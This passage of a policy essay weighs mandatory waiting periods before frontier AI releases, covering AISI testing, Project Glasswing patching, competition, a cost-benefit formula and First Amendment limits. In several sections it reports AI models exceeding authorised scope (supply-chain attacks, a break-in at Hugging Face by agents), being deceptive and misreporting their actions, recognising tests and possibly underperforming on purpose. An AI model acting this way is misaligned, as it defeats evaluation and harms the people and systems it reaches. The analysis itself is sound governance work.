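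In different simulations run by AISI, Astra was more likely than Sol or the older GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The simulations don't show how often Astra would do this in real use, but they cast doubt on a general claim that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol. If a 30-day wait had begun on 3 September, everyone could have read the findings before the launch.

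It is less clear how a regulator should respond to a bad result. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. A rule against releasing any model that can be jailbroken would therefore block them all, as Anthropic complained in June. The effort a jailbreak takes is more informative than whether one exists. For two models released six months apart, AISI needed 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak one as the other. A regulator could set a minimum level of effort, but would need to revise it regularly as attackers' methods improve.

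More time for testing can also change how dangerous a model appears. AISI found that raising an AI agent's computing limit in a test changes how capable it appears, so a test that is rushed or uses little computing power can make a model look safer than it is. Specialist firms can do some of the testing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for Sol, but that neither solved any in the hardest category.

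Testing also carries risks. In 2026 AISI ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks and found that in some runs agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI has since tightened its security. A law that sent every frontier model to several outside testers would create more opportunities for such incidents unless it also set standards for containing the models.

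### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how the speaker's team first saw this awareness arise spontaneously. In perhaps 1 or 2% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet remarked that it might be facing a test of whether it would abandon its goal. The team saw more signs of this awareness in OpenAI's o3.

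In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models acting as research assistants at an AI company would sabotage safety research. They also measured whether the models could tell the exercise from real work. The artificial setting was part of what helped models recognise the test, so AISI made it more realistic. Models could then no longer reliably tell real tasks run in that setting from the same kind of work done for users. But when asked, they could still distinguish alignment tests from harmless real work, because the tasks themselves revealed that they were tests.

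In later tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage the research. AISI called this encouraging but warned that every model it tested could recognise the scenarios as tests when prompted. Good behaviour in the tests is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although this doesn't prove that the models recognised the scenarios without being asked or would have behaved worse in real work.

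Apollo Research (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems for deception, says models sometimes behave differently when they suspect a test. In Astra's system card, OpenAI lists test recognition as one of the limits on what the model's alignment results show. Astra's perfect record on the honeypots could reflect better behaviour, better detection of honeypots, or both.

A longer wait wouldn't do much about this, because another month of recognisable tests would produce more of the same doubtful evidence. Deeper access would help more, because testers who can read a model's reasoning may notice when it mentions a possible test, and a model is less likely to mistake records of real work for a test. OpenAI also ran Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given its coding tool, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour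 as Sol. A law could require developers to share such records during the wait.

Tests of whether a model *can* do something dangerous are less vulnerable to the model knowing that it is being tested. If a model writes a working attack, it has the ability, whether or not it knew about the test. A model could deliberately underperform, so failing a task is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. Still, a wait is better suited to finding abilities and weak safeguards than to predicting how a model will behave when it thinks nobody is watching.

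### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The best evidence on preparation comes from Anthropic's decision to give defenders a powerful hacking model before the public had access. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It withheld the model from the public and launched Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use it to repair their own software. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026).

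Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations. On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before getting access. Politics may partly explain the slow expansion, since Lee's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (2026) says the administration blocked an expansion on 30 April.

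Fable 5 went on general sale on 9 June, which gave the original partners 63 days and the new ones at most seven. After the release, Fable's safeguards against hacking gave them some protection. But Anthropic's lead over other developers was already shrinking. By early May, AISI had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that the recent gains weren't limited to one family of models.

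Partners who could repair their own code used the time well. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, reports that they had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

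Progress on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, was much slower. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects and collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's count for day 45, when it had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects and knew of 97 that had been patched. Of the 530 reported vulnerabilities that Anthropic classed as high or critical, 75 had a patch.

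Finding flaws had become easy, but people still had to check each one, write a repair and distribute it. Anthropic said a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that outside firms had reviewed only 1,900 of the candidates by late May. The firms confirmed 90.8% of these as real, but the 1,900 were probably not a random sample. Maintainers also had reason to be wary of the model's judgement. Mythos had rated eight of the 27 flaws with a public identification number as critical, but only one of the eight kept that rating after independent scoring and review by maintainers.

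In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic hadn't released enough detail for outsiders to check its claims. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding vulnerabilities than other models.

Later figures support him on the patches, at least for open source. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November, with 217 marked as fixed. The ledger had grown by almost 12,000 findings since 8 September, but only 15 more were marked as fixed. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six, all of low severity.

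VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities and has been sceptical of the project from the start, but it took these numbers from Anthropic's ledger. The ledger probably misses some repairs. Anthropic said in May that maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it, and more than 1,600 findings are now counted as duplicates, some of which other people may have found and fixed first. The ledger also leaves out most of what the partners did in their own code. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports Anthropic's October estimate that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That figure counts discoveries rather than repairs, and Anthropic got it from a survey of some partners.

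VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 officially numbered vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. The low number could mean that the danger was exaggerated, as VulnCheck took it to mean, or that the precautions worked, since the model was restricted and many findings were still secret.

### Would a fixed public wait have done the same?

A waiting period alone would have given defenders little more than a release date to prepare for. They could have installed overdue updates and put more staff on duty, but without access to the model they couldn't have used it to search their code. Glasswing's benefits came from early access, and a law intended to achieve the same result would have to provide for it.

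A badly drafted waiting period could even have blocked Project Glasswing. California's definition of deployment excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, but Glasswing partners used Anthropic's model to examine their own software. If a waiting period banned all deployment under that definition, Anthropic arguably couldn't have given them access until it ended. The law would need a narrow exception for vetted defenders.

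The usual 30 days would also be too short for software repairs. Anthropic describes an industry convention of publishing a flaw's details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one is ready sooner, so that users have time to update. An average repair takes two weeks, so the process would take about 59 days from when a maintainer receives the report. The first partners' 63 days would cover this only if they found every flaw in the first four days. Even seven months wasn't enough for volunteer maintainers with hundreds of reports to check, and funding them would probably help more than a longer delay.

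A fixed wait would still have some advantages over a voluntary programme. Every defender, including those Anthropic didn't select, would know the earliest release date, and a government couldn't shorten the period with a phone call. The rule would also apply to developers with less interest in defence. Anthropic warned in June that many other companies would probably have models like Mythos within six to twelve months and could release them without safeguards. But a national wait wouldn't bind foreign developers that publish weights abroad.

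Preparation is unusually effective against hacking, because the tool that finds a flaw can also help repair it. Vaccines and other defences against a new biological weapon take far longer than a month to develop. During a wait, companies that make DNA to order could tighten their checks on customers and hospitals could review their plans, but most of the protection would have to come from the model's safeguards or from withholding the model.

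### Do developers wait long enough?

Developers have a financial incentive to cut testing short, because they get the revenue from an early launch while much of the harm from a bad one falls on other people. Press reports are consistent with this. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week, and the company replied that it hadn't cut corners. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing.

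OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. That could well be true, so shorter tests aren't necessarily worse. These reports also relied largely on unnamed people and covered only one company.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests the opposite. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber abilities, the highest level in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would expand its tests and slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the evidence about Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents.

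OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. By OpenAI's own measurements, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The launch began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI hadn't published an earlier launch date, so the length of the delay is unknown, but the company used the time to strengthen the model's protections.

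OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

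These decisions refute the strongest form of the premise, that developers never hold back a valuable model, but they don't show that the law is unnecessary. Astra's delay followed a public disaster that had made another failure very damaging. The delay also wasn't purely voluntary, because OpenAI's framework required the safeguards, and California law has required large developers to follow their own frameworks since January. Shelving GPT-6.1 sacrificed less revenue because OpenAI had just launched GPT-6 and could keep selling it. A company that had fallen behind and had nothing comparable to sell would find the same decision much harder.

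Anthropic's restraint with Mythos had limits too. On 2 June it wrote that it had not built safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that had. Seven days later it released Fable 5, with safeguards that it evidently considered good enough. Amazon's researchers had found a way around them by the end of that week. Anthropic may have been finishing the safeguards when it wrote the June post, and it disputes the importance of the jailbreak. Still, a week is a very short time in which to go from reporting no adequate safeguards to selling a product that depends on them.

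Leading developers sometimes delay a release for weeks, or cancel it, when their own tests alarm them. They are less likely to wait for evidence that only outsiders would find, or for repairs to other people's software. The public also can't count on every developer to be as careful as the most careful one.

### What kind of rule the premises support

Each premise supports some rules much better than others:

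| | A wait for every frontier release | A wait for open weights | A wait above a capability threshold | A blocking power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some releases can't be undone | No | Strongly | Only for open weights | Yes, if used before open weights appear |
| Outsiders can learn in time | Yes, if they get access | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they find serious danger |
| Others can prepare | Weakly | Partly | Yes, mainly for hacking | No |
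| Developers won't wait long enough | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, if they would ignore a bad result |

Only the premise about outside testing gives much support to a wait for every frontier release. If dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, as Anderljung and colleagues argued, nobody can know in advance which models need closer testing, which is a reason to test all of them. Testers can do much of that work before a model is finished, so a universal wait would mainly ensure that the developer can't launch before they report. The wait could be short, and it could end early once the results are in.

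The case for a mandatory wait is much stronger for models with open weights. Once the weights are released, discovering a flaw can no longer keep the model from spreading, so even a modest chance of finding a serious flaw beforehand may justify a month's delay. The wait is less valuable for an open model that only matches what others have already published, so a law could exempt such models.

The need for time to prepare justifies a wait only for models with a new dangerous ability that somebody can defend against. For hacking, the patching figures suggest a wait of about 60 days, with early access for defenders. But someone has to measure the ability before the law can apply the threshold, and the developer usually tests first. OpenAI's early warning about Astra suggests that a developer can recognise such a model several weeks before launch. A statute could require the developer to report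 as soon as its tests show that a model has reached the threshold, and let a regulator make its own finding in case the developer sees no danger where others would.

A wait isn't enough when a test finds a serious problem. GPT-6.1 Astra would have been just as deceptive after 30 days unless OpenAI had fixed it. A developer that would release such a model anyway can wait until the period ends, while one willing to withhold it doesn't need to be ordered to. The premise about developers' incentives therefore supports giving regulators the power to block a release more than it supports a wait, provided the regulator gets the evidence in time.

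In the invented case, a 30-day wait from 2 March 2027 could have given outside testers access to the model 18 days before the company's own staff discovered the failing safeguards. The wait would end on 1 April even if the safeguards still failed. If the company launched the model through an API, a regulator could still order it offline on 2 April, after a day of possible misuse. If the company published the weights instead, the order would have to come before they were available to download.

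## What a mandatory wait would cost

A 30-day wait has a drawback even when the testers find nothing, because everyone who would have used the model does without it for up to a month. Critics also say it would help foreign rivals, come too late for dangers that arise before release, and let officials use delays for political ends. In the United States, it might also violate the First Amendment.

### Lost benefits

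The best evidence on how regulation affects release dates comes from Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI compared the models' availability in the EU and the UK with their availability in the United States, then used public sources to judge why some arrived late or never.

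Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power or poor language support. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially its rules on training models with personal data. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that companies often cite the AI Act too, but GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed anything. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the period, and enforcement hadn't started.

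The study hasn't been through formal peer review, and a company short of computing power may have an incentive to blame a regulator for a delay. The study counts late releases but doesn't measure what Europeans lost, which may often have been little. GovAI reports one case in which Europeans had to wait for the highest-ranked model of the time. The web version of Claude 3 Opus reached them 71 days late, but European developers could use the model through the API as soon as Americans could. GovAI found no delays for models publicly released in the first five months of 2026.

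A mandatory wait would have a known length but would affect every covered release. Even if all the EU delays had lasted 71 days, the average over all 375 releases would be under eight days, leaving aside models that never arrived. A 30-day wait that pushed every launch back by the full 30 days would cause nearly four times as much delay as European regulation did. But launches could slip by less than that, because developers can do their own testing during the wait. The company in the invented case loses no time if it gives notice by 2 March. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Markeviciute that policymakers should consider delayed access when they design AI rules. A legislature could do so by letting the waiting period start while developers are still testing.

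A wait before release takes away nothing that customers are using, and they and their competitors would get the new model on the same day. Losing a model already in use is different, and some customers say that even short interruptions can ruin them. Legion, the legal software company that sued over the June export order, had lost a model that its product depended on. It told the court that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact", Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*.

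The objection is stronger for people who defend computer systems. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Software makers often publish a security fix in their code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Attackers can already use that model, so a law that kept a better one from defenders for a month could do real damage. This is another reason to exempt early access for vetted defenders.

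### Competition

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of capability. Epoch found that 17 models took first place between February 2024 and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error, so meaningful leads probably lasted somewhat longer.

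According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The table compares this pace with three possible waits. Some companies asked for 14 days in the talks before the June executive order, and the draft order allowed 90, as ITPro reported. Epoch AI also estimates that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

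| | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier progress in that time, in index points | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| As a share of the median lead | 29% | 61% | 184% |
| As a share of the open models' lag | 11% | 25% | 74% |
| As a share of the Chinese models' lag | 7% | 14% | 42% |

A 30-day wait is long compared with the time a model stays on top, but if all the leading developers have to wait, they still release their models in the same order. Developers keep training during the wait, so the tenth model comes out about 30 days late, not 300. Revenue and user feedback would also arrive later, which might slow development a little.

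Foreign rivals are a better reason to worry, because an American wait wouldn't bind them. Chinese models have trailed American ones by as little as four months. With a lag that short, a 30-day wait would leave the American public with models about three months ahead of China's, and a 90-day wait would leave it with models about one month ahead. The wait wouldn't limit how American companies could use their own models internally, so it would reduce the country's sales and wider use of the models more than its technical knowledge.

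Long waits also lose value as open models catch up. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that holding back proprietary models only works until open ones match them, after which anyone can use the same abilities without guardrails. Open models lag further behind in hacking than in general ability; Epoch AI found in October that they trailed by six to seven months in cyber tests. A 30-day wait is much shorter than either lag, but a 90-day wait would take up most of the lag in general ability.

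TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) warned that even a voluntary review could disrupt release cycles and the plans of companies that build on new models. A fixed wait would probably be less disruptive than the present arrangement, because everyone could work out the earliest launch date from the notice.

### A break-even calculation

How dangerous would models have to be for a wait to pay for itself? Suppose a wait delays a launch by *T* days and each day costs society *b* dollars in lost benefits, so that the total cost is *bT*. Suppose also that the model has a serious defect with probability *p*, that the defect would cause harm *L*, and that the wait averts a share *q* of this harm. The expected benefit of the wait is then *pqL*, and it equals the cost when

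*p = bT / (qL)*

If the true probability is higher than this, the wait is worth having.

The table uses invented figures to illustrate a case in which each day of delay costs $10 million and the wait averts half the harm.

| Delay | Total cost | Break-even *p* if harm is $1 billion | If harm is $10 billion | If harm is $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $140 million | 28% | 2.8% | 0.28% |
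| 30 days | $300 million | 60% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 90 days | $900 million | Never breaks even | 18% | 1.8% |

A 30-day wait is a poor way to prevent billion-dollar accidents, because more than half of all models would need a serious defect to justify it. For a $100 billion disaster, the wait would be justified if about one model in 167 had such a defect. At 24 frontier releases a year, that is about one defective model every seven years.

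Nobody knows the real probability that a release will cause a disaster. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents leading labs have recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. If each of the 375 releases in GovAI's study had carried a 0.6% chance of such a disaster, the chance of avoiding one altogether would have been only about one in ten. The lack of a known disaster is therefore some evidence that the risk has been lower than that so far. But most of those models were too weak to cause a disaster, so their record is a poor guide to the risk from the next one.

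The results depend heavily on *q*. If testers don't get access to the model, *q* is close to zero and no wait is worthwhile. For a model behind an API, the developer can fix a defect after launch, so the wait may avert only the harm that would have happened in the first few weeks. If that harm is 5% of the total, the break-even probability for a $100 billion harm rises from 0.6% to 6%. *q* should be higher for open weights, unless a foreign developer is about to publish an equally capable model.

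The formula also treats *q* as fixed, although a longer wait should catch more defects. At a probability of 0.6% and a harm of $100 billion, the expected harm without a wait is $600 million, and a 30-day wait removes half of it. Extending the wait to 90 days would cost another $600 million and avert at most the remaining $300 million, so the extra 60 days wouldn't be worth it on these figures.

The daily cost is also a guess. It should include only the value the new model adds, because customers can keep using the old one. If a model sped up medical research enough to be worth an extra $50 million a day, the break-even probability for a $100 billion harm would be 3%. Many people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid an irreversible catastrophe, which a single figure for *L* doesn't capture. The formula also leaves out the cost of running the scheme, the risk that officials abuse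 it, and any harm the model does before release.

### Danger before release

That last omission matters because a model can do harm before it is released. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

A wait between notice and release would not have prevented this, since the harm came from testing. It could make such incidents slightly more likely by keeping a model in the company's laboratories for longer. In the invented case, staff use the model for 50 days before a launch on 1 April. If notice on 20 March pushes the launch to 19 April, they use it for 68 days, and outside testers run their own experiments at the same time. A long wait would also widen the gap between the models companies have and those the public can use. A new leading model appears about every seven weeks, so a company forced to wait 90 days might already be using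 a better model by the time it released the delayed one.

An earlier trigger would not necessarily prevent harm. The EU's notification duty can start during training, but it only requires a company to tell a regulator that the model exists. Amodei's proposed wait would begin with internal use and restrict work on successor models. It exempts safety work, as any such rule must, because a company has to test its model to learn whether it is dangerous. Such a rule would probably have allowed the test in which the attack on Hugging Face began.

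A requirement that developers show their test environment is secure before running dangerous experiments in it might have helped. They could start as soon as the environment passed the check, so the rule would delay them less than a fixed wait. It might still have failed in July, since an outside inspector could have overlooked whatever let the agents out. A power to halt internal use, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, could stop further tests after such an attack, but it could prevent the first attack only if an official knew of the danger beforehand.

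### Capacity, favour and pressure

A wait during which nobody examines the model delays its release just as much as one that finds a serious flaw. The UK's AISI evaluated more than 30 models in about two years, or roughly 15 a year, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The American centre, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to Jordamøn's *LLMs on Lockdown* (2026).

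If developers release about 24 frontier models a year, these bodies are already testing at roughly the scale needed to cover them. But the totals don't show how thorough the tests were, and one evaluation may cover only a single ability. AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards took about three months. A 30-day review of every model would require either more staff or a quick screening of all models with close study of a few.

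Regulators may also struggle to keep their tests up to date. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, support requiring government approval for dangerous models but warn that American agencies may make rules too slowly for a technology that changes this fast. A list of required tests that takes two years to revise would be out of date most of the time. A statute could let the agency update the list through a faster procedure, with an expiry date on each change so that mistakes don't last.

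The other fear about regulators is that they would use a wait to reward friends and punish enemies. If the wait is the same length for everyone, officials have nothing to bargain with. The danger arises when they can extend it, waive it or end it early. Antitrust agencies, which can end their own waiting periods early, have gone from granting most requests to do so to granting none.

Recent events make this fear reasonable. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told European leaders that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026). Sixteen months later the same administration was approving OpenAI's customers one at a time. A company can't assume that officials will view AI the same way when its next model is ready.

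The Commerce Department also faces questions about favouritism over chip exports. The New York Times reported that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce said it had followed proper procedure, and House Democrats opened an inquiry into the Secretary's decisions. Nobody has proved wrongdoing, but a department with discretion over valuable products will attract such suspicions.

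A legislature could remove most of the temptation by fixing the length of the wait in the statute, allowing one extension for stated reasons, and requiring the agency to publish every waiver. It could also make the wait end automatically once the required tests are done. These limits would leave the regulator with somewhat less flexibility, but a serious danger calls for the power to block a release anyway.

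### Prior restraint and the First Amendment

In the United States, a developer would probably challenge a mandatory wait as a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it takes place. Courts distrust such bans much more than penalties imposed afterwards, because a ban keeps the public from hearing and judging the speech. The challenge works only if releasing a model is speech, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a language model's output counts as speech.

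The closest precedent is a 1990s case about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed an arms export licence. A federal judge ruled that his source code was speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the restrictions were unconstitutional. According to SAN, the court then withdrew the panel's opinion for a rehearing, which never finished because the government had relaxed its rules. Bernstein's victory therefore doesn't bind other courts.

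Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training a model but not its weights. Engineers write and discuss training code in a language they can read, whereas the weights are trillions of numbers that nobody reads and that work more like the machine instructions the Bernstein panel didn't protect. But they expect courts to protect what people write with a model's help, as an extension of the user's own speech.

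The distinction is sensible, but a court might reject it. A developer could argue that a language model's function is to produce text, so banning the weights also bans everything people would have written with them. The Supreme Court has also recognised a right to receive speech, even from foreign propagandists, who have no constitutional rights of their own. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme. This seems prudent, since the protections would improve the scheme even if no court required them.

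If a court treated the wait like an order to stop a newspaper from publishing, it would almost certainly strike the wait down. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The test from that case requires "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine The Progressive from printing what he thought was a recipe for a hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after another paper published the information. A general wait couldn't meet the Pentagon Papers test, because it applies before anyone has evidence about the particular model.

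A court would more likely treat the wait as a licensing rule. Courts allow some licensing of speech if the scheme includes safeguards, which the Supreme Court developed in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case on film censorship, and in related cases. Mark and Scher list four of them:

- The law sets clear standards for approval and refusal.
- The official decides promptly.
- The applicant can go to court.
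- The government has to justify a refusal.

A short wait does well on promptness because it ends automatically, so no official can refuse release by doing nothing. An extension is harder to defend. The law would need to name the missing test or specific danger that justifies one, set a deadline, and let a judge review the evidence quickly. If release counted as speech, the FRONTIER Act would be vulnerable on judicial review because it keeps courts from reviewing the factual basis of a provisional order for up to 45 days.

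The result would also depend on whether the rule targets particular content. A wait for every model above a compute threshold applies regardless of what the model's answers are about. A court would probably uphold it if it were substantially related to an important government interest, and preventing mass deaths surely qualifies. A rule that delays models because they can explain how to make a pathogen looks more like a content restriction. The government would then need a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule.

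The government might be able to meet that standard. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let it ban even training in peaceful conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher argue that a court could also accept a restriction on models that help build biological weapons, though they expect courts to be more sceptical about loss of control. The analogy is weaker for a general wait, because the government had already identified the terrorist groups, while most delayed models would be harmless.

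Under these tests, a wait for all models is easier to defend as neutral but delays many harmless ones, while a wait only for models with dangerous abilities is narrower but depends on content. The legal risk is greatest for open-weight models, where a wait would do the most good, because putting a file online for anyone to download looks much more like publishing than running a paid service does. Exempting models no more capable than those already available would help. Without that exemption, a developer could argue that the law silences Americans while equally dangerous Chinese models stay online.

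Even laws that only require disclosure now face a First Amendment challenge. xAI sued over California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal found that the law probably doesn't violate the First Amendment, because it gives customers information about a commercial product (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). The company, now called SpaceXAI, has appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling in its favour could threaten the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

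A mandatory wait restricts release instead of compelling speech, so the appeal wouldn't decide whether a wait is lawful. But a regulator needs a report on the model to use the wait well, and it would lose that report if a court struck down duties to report. Confidential reports to a regulator might be legally safer than public ones, though the argument that reports give customers commercial information wouldn't support them.

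### Less restrictive alternatives

*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a draft federal statute that requires neither a licence nor a waiting period. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, relies instead on published safety frameworks and ordinary liability law, which makes a careless company pay for the harm it causes. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years would have to publish a framework stating when they would stop training or deployment, how they manage risks from internal use, and how they widen access in stages. The Federal Trade Commission could seek penalties and injunctions.

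Liability has an advantage over a fixed wait. A developer that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to delay a model that worries it and release a harmless one at once, without a regulator having to decide which is which. Ball's definition of a critical safety incident also includes the first time a model reaches a dangerous threshold in the company's framework. In the invented case, the 20 March discovery could count as such an incident, whereas the FRONTIER Act wouldn't require the company to report it. But Ball's draft leaves the company to specify in its framework whom it will tell and when, so a regulator might not learn of the discovery before launch.

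Liability works worst for the largest harms. A company worth $20 billion can't pay for $100 billion of damage, so a lawsuit could make it pay at most a fifth of the cost. Victims of an attack would also have to prove that the model contributed to it. Under Ball's draft, courts would consider how the developer distributed the model and whether it controlled the system that caused the harm. The draft creates no presumption either way, but a developer of open weights would surely argue that it had no control over a stranger's copy. Liability may therefore be least effective for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

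Staged release, which begins with a small group of users, is less burdensome for hosted models. GovAI notes that in 2026 companies gave only selected organisations access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind. Some customers benefit from the first day, and the developer can stop the rollout if something goes wrong. But customers outside the group still wait, and if the government picks the members, the problem of favouritism returns. Open weights can no longer be released in stages once one recipient has leaked them.

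Another option is to let the government block dangerous releases without delaying the rest, as the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also wants the government to have this power, according to Lau and colleagues. California may consider something similar, since recommendations it published on 18 November include ways for the state to respond to emergencies. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) doesn't specify what those ways are.

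For a hosted model, a blocking power is clearly better than a universal wait. It doesn't delay harmless models, and a late order still prevents most of the damage. It would also be easier to defend under the First Amendment, because the government would have to produce evidence about a particular model. But for open weights, an official can use the power only if the test results arrive before the weights are released. A law would have to require the developer to submit the results some days ahead and hold the weights back in the meantime. That is a waiting period, though it could be much shorter than 30 days if outside testers had started early.
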